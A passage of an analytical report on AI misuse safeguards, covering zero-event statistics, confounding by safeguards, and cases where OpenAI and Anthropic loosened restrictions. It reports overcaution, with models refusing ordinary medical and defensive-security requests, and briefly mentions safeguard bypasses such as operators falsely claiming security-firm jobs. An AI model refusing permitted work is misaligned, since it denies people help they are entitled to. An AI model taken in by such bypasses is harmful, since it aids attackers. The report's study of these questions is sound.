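Government pressure best fits the differences in how quickly these changes were made. Regulators in California and Europe had raised concerns about Grok, Canadian ministers had called in OpenAI, and the US government ordered the restrictions on Fable 5. No comparable pressure is known to have prompted Anthropic's two policy updates, which it released on its own timetable. The history of the shooter's account also supports this explanation. OpenAI had reviewed and banned the account long before anyone died, but it made its promises to Canada only after the killings and the press reports had made that decision a political problem.

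However, public pressure is hard to separate from the severity of the harm. Ministers summoned OpenAI because eight people had died. OpenAI's earlier change to its referral criteria is also a counterexample, since the company apparently made it without a public scandal. The comparison covers five changes that attracted enough attention to leave a record. It omits misuse that led to a quiet change or to none, which probably makes publicity look more important than it is.

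Misuse seems to have influenced what the rules cover more than when they change. Anthropic's clauses on drone software and networks of fake accounts closely match what it had found customers doing. If pressure largely determines when rules change, victims who know what happened to them will get new rules sooner than those who don't. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself on X can complain the same day, whereas a dissident may never learn that someone used Claude to build the system that tracks them.

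## What a period without observed harm can show

Most of the changes compared above made rules stricter after someone had found misuse. Developers can also argue that a long period without serious harm justifies looser safeguards. Geer (2015), writing about computer security, voiced this reasoning as an imagined member of the public who is tired of warnings about a "Digital Pearl Harbor". This person argues that if such an attack were all that likely, "it would have happened by now", and that every day without one makes it more likely that it never will.

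Applied to an AI model, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody has detected a serious attack that used the model.
2. Such attacks are therefore rare.
3. They would still be rare with weaker safeguards, and with the next model.
4. The safeguards get in the way of legitimate users, so the developer should loosen them.

### The rule of three

Seeing no cases does not mean that the rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. Suppose each of n independent attempts has the same probability p of causing the harm. The chance that none of them causes it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

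(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided they have more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 300 such operations can put the upper limit on the complication rate at 1%.

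The limit means that if the true rate were any higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no cases. The probability that the true rate is below the limit also depends on what the analyst believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3.

For AI misuse, n has to be the number of real attempts to cause the harm. A billion harmless conversations about recipes and spreadsheets do not test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The attempts must also be independent, which they are not when attackers copy each other's methods. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independence can make analysts far too confident as failure-free tests accumulate. Under its most cautious assumptions, confidence in the software's reliability rises for a while and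 then falls towards zero. One way to understand this is that a very long run of successes could also mean the tests were all much alike.

### Time and imperfect detection

Developers rarely know how many people have attempted a serious attack, so it is easier to work with time. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate of r a year, and the provider detects each with probability d, the chance of detecting none in t years is e^(−r × d × t). Setting this to 5% gives:

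highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ (d × t)

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives medical researchers two questions to ask when a study finds no side effects: how thorough the search was, and how many patients it covered for how long. These correspond roughly to d and t. According to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, drug-safety analysts sometimes multiply the number of known cases by up to 10 to allow for under-reporting. With no known cases, the result is still zero, so the formula adjusts the amount of observation instead.

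The table gives the highest plausible number of attacks a year after a period in which the provider detected none:

| Years observed | All attacks detected | 30% detected | 10% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

Two years without a detected case are compatible with about five attacks a year if the provider detects 30% of them. To support a limit of one attack a century, the provider would need 300 years without a detected case if it detected every attack, or 1,000 years if it detected 30%. Both periods are longer than any AI model will be on sale.

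Years without observed cases are still some evidence that campaigns are less frequent than first estimated. The analyst who started with a Gamma(1, 2) prior, which has a mean of 0.5 campaigns a year, would lower the estimate to about 0.38 after two years with no detected cases, if each campaign had a 30% chance of being detected. Geer's member of the public is right that the estimate should fall but exaggerates how much.

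Makers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that existing test fleets might need tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety by driving alone. Evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the driving needed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, asked how far cars must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The standard calculation gives 275 million miles. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles would be enough, but with only 10% prior confidence, their cautious method requires 476 million.

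An AI developer could use capability tests in the same way. If the tests showed convincingly that a model cannot help with a weapon, a short period without observed harm might be enough, because most of the confidence would come from the tests.

### Safeguards as a confounder

Even a reliable estimate of a low rate of harm would apply only to the model with its safeguards on. The rate may be low because few people wanted to misuse the model, or because the safeguards stopped those who did.

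If safeguards stop a share s of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and nothing else changes when the developer removes them, then:

rate without safeguards = rate with safeguards ÷ (1 − s)

A clean record is weaker evidence about whether a developer needs its safeguards when those safeguards work well. If they stop half of attacks, the rate of successful attacks would be twice as high without them, and if they stop 99%, it would be 100 times as high. An upper limit of five successful attacks a year with safeguards would therefore rise to 10 without them in the first case and 500 in the second.

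Attackers would probably also change their behaviour. More people might try once they heard that the model had stopped refusing, and some who now use other models might switch to it. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that the user in the case of the grant application for chikungunya virus research responded to a refusal by using VPNs to reach less restricted models. A strongly protected model can therefore have a clean record because people who would have misused it turned to other models.

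This makes it harder to interpret the most favourable record Anthropic has published, the absence of malicious hacking on its better-protected Fable and Mythos models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards refused some prompts or sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If benchmark scores measured with safeguards on can understate a model's abilities, the number of crimes committed with the model can understate them too.

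When a safety monitor makes a self-driving car brake and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how analysts use data recorded just before the braking to reconstruct what would have happened without it. An AI developer could similarly run blocked requests through a copy of its model without safeguards, in a closed environment, and ask experts how useful the answers would have been. The developer would still have to guess what the user would have done next.

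Such reconstructions require detailed records. Salako and Muhammad found that error counts that don't separate false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. An AI provider that recorded only "no incident this month" would have even less information.

### From a weaker model to a stronger one

Developers release new models every few months, so a long record without observed harm usually covers several of them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to count old evidence in part when conditions change. Its example is a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and now has to operate in summer. If we are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Additional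 winter data helps less and less because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

The car stays the same in this example, and the researchers leave changes to the system for future work. A stronger AI model is a harder case because there is good reason to think it is more dangerous if misused. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has ten steps and an attacker using the old model has a 70% chance of completing each one. The attacker then has about a 3% chance of completing all ten. If the new model raises the chance at each step to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 35%, or about 12 times as high. Attackers using the old model might have failed for years at a few steps that the new model makes easy.

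Evidence transfers better from a stronger model to a weaker one than the reverse. If a strong model has been in wide use with certain safeguards and caused little harm, a weaker model with the same safeguards and similar users will probably cause no more. A developer can also reuse what it has learned about users, such as how many attempt fraud, although a stronger model may attract different criminals.

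### The cost of false refusals

A developer should be willing to loosen a safeguard against a rare disaster if the safeguard does a great deal of everyday harm, even though these calculations seem to suggest otherwise. There is evidence that some safeguards do that much harm.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) reported that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4%. Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered, at least as often as the others. It also refused 99.4% of the cases in a test of rare-disease diagnosis, including many about severe metabolic disorders in children. The tests did not involve real patients, but a doctor with a similar case might have received no help.

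Refusals can also harm people who defend computer systems. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students protecting live networks in a competition. Three models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals, and 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack. Students who explained that they had permission got more refusals, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim falsely. The models are from 2024, so the rates may be out of date.

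A refusal doesn't protect anyone if another model gives the same answer. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused to research a technique for removing human DNA from clinical samples. Four leading open-weight models all completed the task, and the expert who wrote the question gave two of them higher marks than Claude Opus 5. The refusal cost the user time and gave the public no obvious protection. However, this was one question with one grader, and it is little evidence about harder tasks where the best closed models are ahead.

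Those who favour loosening can also object to the rule of three, because its upper limit is the highest rate the data do not rule out and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* acknowledges that drug regulators who use the rule may overestimate the frequency of an unobserved side effect. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the result becomes more pessimistic when analysts combine several limits. If a provider that detects 30% of attacks has seen none of five kinds in two years, adding the five separate limits gives 25 attacks a year, whereas treating the five kinds as one group gives a limit of five.

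This is a good objection to using the limit as a forecast, but it does not make a period without observed harm evidence of safety. A developer comparing downsides still has to decide how much weight to give a disaster it cannot rule out. The downsides of refusals are a better reason to find out directly what happens when safeguards change.

### Measuring the effect of a small change

A developer can quickly see whether common, less serious misuse increases after a change in safeguards. Suppose a developer detects 400 attempted scams in a typical month (all figures in this part are invented). Chance alone would usually move that count by no more than about 40, so a jump to 480 after the change would be noticeable within a month.

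A randomised trial gives stronger evidence because it removes the confounder. The provider could give a random half of its customers a looser classifier and change nothing for the rest. If it then detected 260 scams in the looser group and 200 in the other, the best estimate would be a 30% increase, with a plausible range of about 8% to 56%. The provider would not need to know what share of scams it detects, as long as that share is the same in both groups. That condition is hard to meet because staff often find criminals through the requests a classifier blocks, so a looser classifier might produce fewer leads and hide the extra scams. The provider would also have to stop criminals from opening new accounts until they got one with the looser classifier.

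Medical researchers use comparison groups for similar reasons. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients given a painkiller. By the rule of three, finding no liver problems would have put the upper limit on their rate at 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even if the drug caused none, so they added a control group of similar size.

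Developers can also loosen safeguards in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this idea to aircraft. Nobody can show before certification that a new aircraft type will fly safely for its whole lifetime, so regulators initially need confidence only in the first months of a small fleet. Experience from those months then supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next period.

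The size of each stage matters. If 10,000 customers use looser safeguards for a year without any cases, and detection is perfect, the upper limit on the rate is three cases per 10,000 customers a year. At that rate, doubling the group could produce up to six cases in the next year, and expanding it to a million customers could produce up to 300. Staging keeps the losses small only if the developer can tolerate the first few cases.

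### When a clean record supports looser safeguards

A developer has good grounds to loosen a safeguard after benign experience when four conditions hold:

- **Frequent events.** The misuse, or the classifier error that permits it, happens often enough for a change to show up in weeks or months.
- **Good detection.** The provider knows roughly what share of cases it finds, and loosening the safeguard will not lower that share.
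- **A reversible change.** Engineers can restore the old safeguard for everyone, which rules out publishing the weights.
- **Bounded harm.** The worst case that is likely before anyone reacts is one the developer and the public could accept.

Everyday health questions on Claude Fable 5 meet these conditions fairly well. Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked, then narrowed the classifier so that people could, for example, ask Fable 5 to interpret a blood test. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Health questions are common, so engineers can check large numbers of the classifier's decisions, and they can restore the old version. Explaining a cholesterol result also gives little help to someone building a weapon. The remaining danger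 is that someone disguises a harmful request as a health question. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish how often the classifier failed to do so, which matters more for safety than the 85% reduction.

Anthropic kept virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked. Nobody is known to have made a weapon with Fable 5, but that is weak evidence that opening these areas to everyone would be safe, because the safeguards were on at the time. Even with perfect detection, six months without an observed attack would be consistent with an underlying rate of six a year. Detection would be far from perfect because the intent behind biological research is so hard to judge, and a group that received help this year might not finish a weapon for several years. Restoring the classifier later would not take back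 the answers already given, and the harm could be catastrophic.

Anthropic admits that, with the safeguards on, Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Its planned trusted access would help researchers and limit who could do harm, but a good record among scientists whose identities Anthropic had checked would be weak evidence of what anonymous users would do with the same abilities.

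## Cases in which developers loosened safeguards after experience in use

In 2019 OpenAI withheld most of its language model GPT-2, then released it in stages over nine months, citing the absence of observed misuse as a reason. This is the clearest case of a developer loosening safeguards on that basis, and one of the earliest. Developers have mostly given other reasons for later relaxations, such as better filters or the drawbacks of refusing harmless requests.

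### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email or automated abuse on social media. OpenAI's main safeguard was to withhold the larger versions from everyone except selected researchers. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February and larger ones in May and August.

In August OpenAI said it planned to release the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, within a few months, but that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this plan. It did not say how much misuse would be enough to do so.

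When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, one of its five findings was "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Another came from Cornell University researchers, who asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and OpenAI said the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. In August, however, OpenAI had said it was more cautious because of research on how convincing synthetic text could be. Comparing each version only with the one already public made the final increase in credibility look small, even though the full model's text was the most convincing yet.

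Some findings were reasons for caution. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but in August the company had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

OpenAI could have missed much of the misuse of GPT-2, because anyone could run the published versions privately and OpenAI had no record of their prompts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff watched public forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing misuse, but no sign that anyone was writing the code for it. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of the launch, and it had declined by mid-May. They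 considered state-sponsored hackers and similar groups the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2, but also the hardest to observe.

Solaiman and colleagues concluded only that the threat from less skilled groups was less immediate than they had thought. They were right to limit their conclusion, because the evidence showed very little about skilled groups and OpenAI could not take the model back if it was wrong.

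I would give more weight to the argument that withholding GPT-2 no longer achieved much.

By August 2019, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, so a determined attacker could probably have obtained a similar model without the release. The likely harm was also limited, since the main fears were spam and propaganda. These two points make the release defensible, and the absence of observed misuse adds only a little support.

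Outsiders disagreed about whether the caution had been necessary. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Staged release works only if nobody leaks the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through its own servers, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

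### The end of the GPT-3 waiting list

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and made developers join a waiting list to use it. On 18 November 2021, it removed the waiting list for supported countries. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress on safeguards, including a free content filter, models that followed instructions better, and reviews of customers' applications before launch.

OpenAI had plenty of experience with GPT-3 in use. VentureBeat reports that by March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using the model in more than 300 applications, which produced 4.5 billion words a day. But the announcement included no figures on misuse.

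Less than four months later, OpenAI disclosed in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had ended the waiting list after becoming more confident that it could detect misuse and respond. This is almost the reverse of the GPT-2 argument, because OpenAI was relying on the misuse it had caught. It gave no estimate of how much it had missed, so outsiders could not tell whether those hundreds were most of the total or a small part of it. OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on incidents that year.

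OpenAI also directly tested one safeguard, its limits on the length of GPT-3's answers. It had set them because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles. In a pilot study of longer answers, it found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were a greater danger. OpenAI published no numbers from the pilot, but the pilot was better evidence for loosening a safeguard than months without a known disaster, because it showed what happened when the limits changed.

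Much of the misuse OpenAI found was common and fairly minor, such as spam for dubious medical products, and the company could cut off any customer. Those are good conditions for learning from use. OpenAI is not known to have brought the waiting list back.

### Faces in DALL-E 2

When OpenAI began previewing its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces. OpenAI said that year that the ban was meant to reduce the risk of deceptive images. It lifted the ban on 19 September.

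Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022) reproduces the email in which OpenAI told users they could edit photos with faces again. OpenAI said many users had asked to try out hairstyles on themselves or change the backgrounds of family photos, and a reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL-E to help patients picture their results. It also said it had improved its filters for sexual, political and violent images, reduced false alarms and built new ways to detect misuse. Users still needed the consent of anyone in a photo they uploaded, although a photo does not show whether that person has agreed.

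OpenAI removed DALL-E's waiting list the same month. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports more than 1.5 million users and 2 million images a day, and credits experience from real use with improving the safety systems. These figures don't show how often people tried to make harmful images or how many of those attempts succeeded.

The case for allowing faces therefore depended on filters whose error rates OpenAI did not publish. OpenAI could restore the ban quickly, but it could not recall fake images already shared. The Grok scandal of 2026 showed how much harm people can do by editing photos of others when filters are weak.

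### The image rules of 2025

OpenAI relaxed its image rules again in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the company applied safety lessons from DALL-E and its video generator, Sora.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the new rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing specific harms. Previously, the model might refuse to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. The new rules could also allow hate symbols in educational contexts and kept stronger protections for people under 18.

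OpenAI let public figures ask not to be depicted, where before it had protected them by default. Willison noted that this was much more permissive than DALL-E's policy. To prevent a damaging picture, public figures also have to know about the opt-out list and use it before anyone makes one.

Jang mainly argued that developers notice the harm a feature might do but overlook the creative and everyday uses that a ban prevents. That is a fair criticism of how companies make these decisions, but she gave no figures for how much harm the looser rules would cause, or for the "more precise technical levers" that she said had helped make the change possible. Jang did not cite competition, but The Decoder suggested pressure from competitors with fewer restrictions, such as xAI, as another possible reason.

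OpenAI is not known to have returned to the earlier rules. In April 2026, the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 described checks on the written request, any uploaded picture and the finished image, each of which can block the image. These checks let the company tighten its rules again without building a new system.

### The adult mode that never launched

In October 2025, Altman announced OpenAI's next planned relaxation, which would let ChatGPT offer erotica to verified adults. OpenAI's 2021 content guidelines had barred sexual material because the company's systems could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

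Divya (2025) reports in *OpenAI May Roll Out ChatGPT Adult Mode In 2026* that users found newer models frustratingly restrictive, and that OpenAI believed new tools for spotting harmful or obsessive behaviour would let it loosen some controls safely. The company wanted a reliable way to check ages before launching adult mode.

The planned launch of ChatGPT's adult mode slipped from December to early 2026. Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* attributes this first delay to a "code red" memo in which Altman told staff to concentrate on the core product. In March 2026 OpenAI put the project on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes opposition from staff, investors and advisors. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026),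 OpenAI wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that there was still no launch date in early September.

Misuse of a competitor's product may have contributed to OpenAI's decision. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, links investors' worries to the sexualised images people had made with Grok. OpenAI did not give that as its reason, and the connection is unconfirmed.

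The age checks also show how user complaints can mislead a developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* notes that some adults complained that ChatGPT had classified them as teenagers, but a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has no reason to complain. A developer that adjusted its age checks mainly in response to complaints would make them steadily more permissive and would hear little about minors being classified as adults, which is the more dangerous mistake.

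### Anthropic's narrower classifiers

Anthropic has published more figures than OpenAI on reducing false refusals. Its first classifier prototype refused 44% of traffic, while its classifiers flagged 0.05% in December 2025. Engineers had narrowed the subjects covered and built classifiers that made fewer mistakes, so the drop was mostly not a loosening in the usual sense.

Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's safeguards in August 2026 by allowing health questions that it had deliberately blocked at launch. If the 85% reduction in Anthropic's own tests also applied to the medical exam questions, the share that Fable 5 refused would fall from 17.4% to about 2.6%, but nobody is known to have repeated the exam test.

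A few weeks before the biology change, Anthropic tightened its cyber safeguards in response to the Amazon bypass. It could loosen one classifier and tighten the other because each covered a different danger. Anthropic is not known to have reversed the biology change.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy limits how far this narrowing can go. For models that could help with known biological or chemical weapons, the company promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. For models that reach the threshold for novel weapons, it promises to extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use. A more capable model might therefore need a broader classifier, even though doctors and researchers are asking for a narrower one.

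### How the cases compare

| Case | Main reasons given | Figures published | Later reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full release (2019) | Little observed misuse; small gain in credibility; others could replicate it | Credibility scores; detector accuracy | Impossible once the weights were public |
| GPT-3, end of waiting list (2021) | Better safeguards and detection | "Hundreds" of actors stopped, disclosed later | Not known to be |
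| DALL-E 2, face editing (2022) | User requests; better filters | Numbers of users and images | Not known to be |
| ChatGPT image rules (2025) | Cost of blanket refusals; more precise controls | None with the stated reasons | Not known to be |
| ChatGPT adult mode (announced 2025) | User frustration; new safety tools | None known | Shelved before launch |
| Claude Fable 5, health questions (2026) | Too many harmless questions blocked | 85% fewer biology-related switches | Not known to be |

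Anthropic openly cited competition when it weakened commitments in its safety framework, but in these product cases, only an outside observer attributed the loosened safeguards to competition.

Of these releases, GPT-2 was the one whose misuse was hardest to detect and the only one the developer could not undo. It turned out to be a tolerable precedent because the main dangers were spam and propaganda. The same argument would be much weaker for publishing the weights of a model that can find zero-day flaws, since the groups most able to exploit it would again be the hardest to observe.

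The change to Fable 5's health answers has better support, because health questions are common and low-risk, and Anthropic can restore the old classifier. DALL-E 2 and the 2025 image rules fall in between, because a fake picture may harm its victim for years even though a developer can change a filter in a day.

### Trusted access

Trusted access, which Anthropic used for Mythos 5, leaves safeguards for the general public unchanged. Anthropic's policy includes exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users. In cybersecurity, developers grant such access mainly because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. OpenAI argued in August 2026 that models like Astra should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

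Vetting lets a provider check claims that a model cannot verify from the conversation alone. The GTG-1002 operators told Claude that they worked for security firms, and Claude could not check. A provider can, for example, verify a person's identity and confirm with an employer that the person is authorised to test a network. It also has to make sure that nobody else uses the account, since criminals have already stolen API keys from legitimate customers.

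A trusted access programme adds some risk even when its vetting is good. In an invented example, 100 customers want to use a model for attacks, and the public safeguards stop 95 of them. The provider then opens such a programme. Forty of the attackers apply, and vetting rejects 36. The four who are accepted face no classifier, and about five of the other 96 still get past the public safeguards, so the number of attackers with useful help rises from five to about nine. If monitoring catches two of the four before they do any damage, the total falls to about seven. The programme is worthwhile if the help it gives defenders prevents more harm than the extra attackers cause.

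Monitoring matters more once a classifier no longer blocks requests. Anthropic's policy keeps threat intelligence, red teaming and bug bounties alongside its exemptions for trusted users. OpenAI's internal monitors for Astra read the model's step-by-step reasoning and alert security staff, who can interrupt risky activity. OpenAI also planned to recommend security controls to outside partners running riskier tests, which leaves more to the partners' discretion than monitoring on its own systems does.

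A provider can review a few hundred trusted organisations much more closely than millions of anonymous customers, and it can withdraw access from any of those organisations, although that won't recover a working exploit a user has already copied. Anyone who steals a trusted customer's key also gets that customer's permissions, so staff need to watch for changes in how an account behaves, such as a hospital's security team suddenly scanning a foreign power company.
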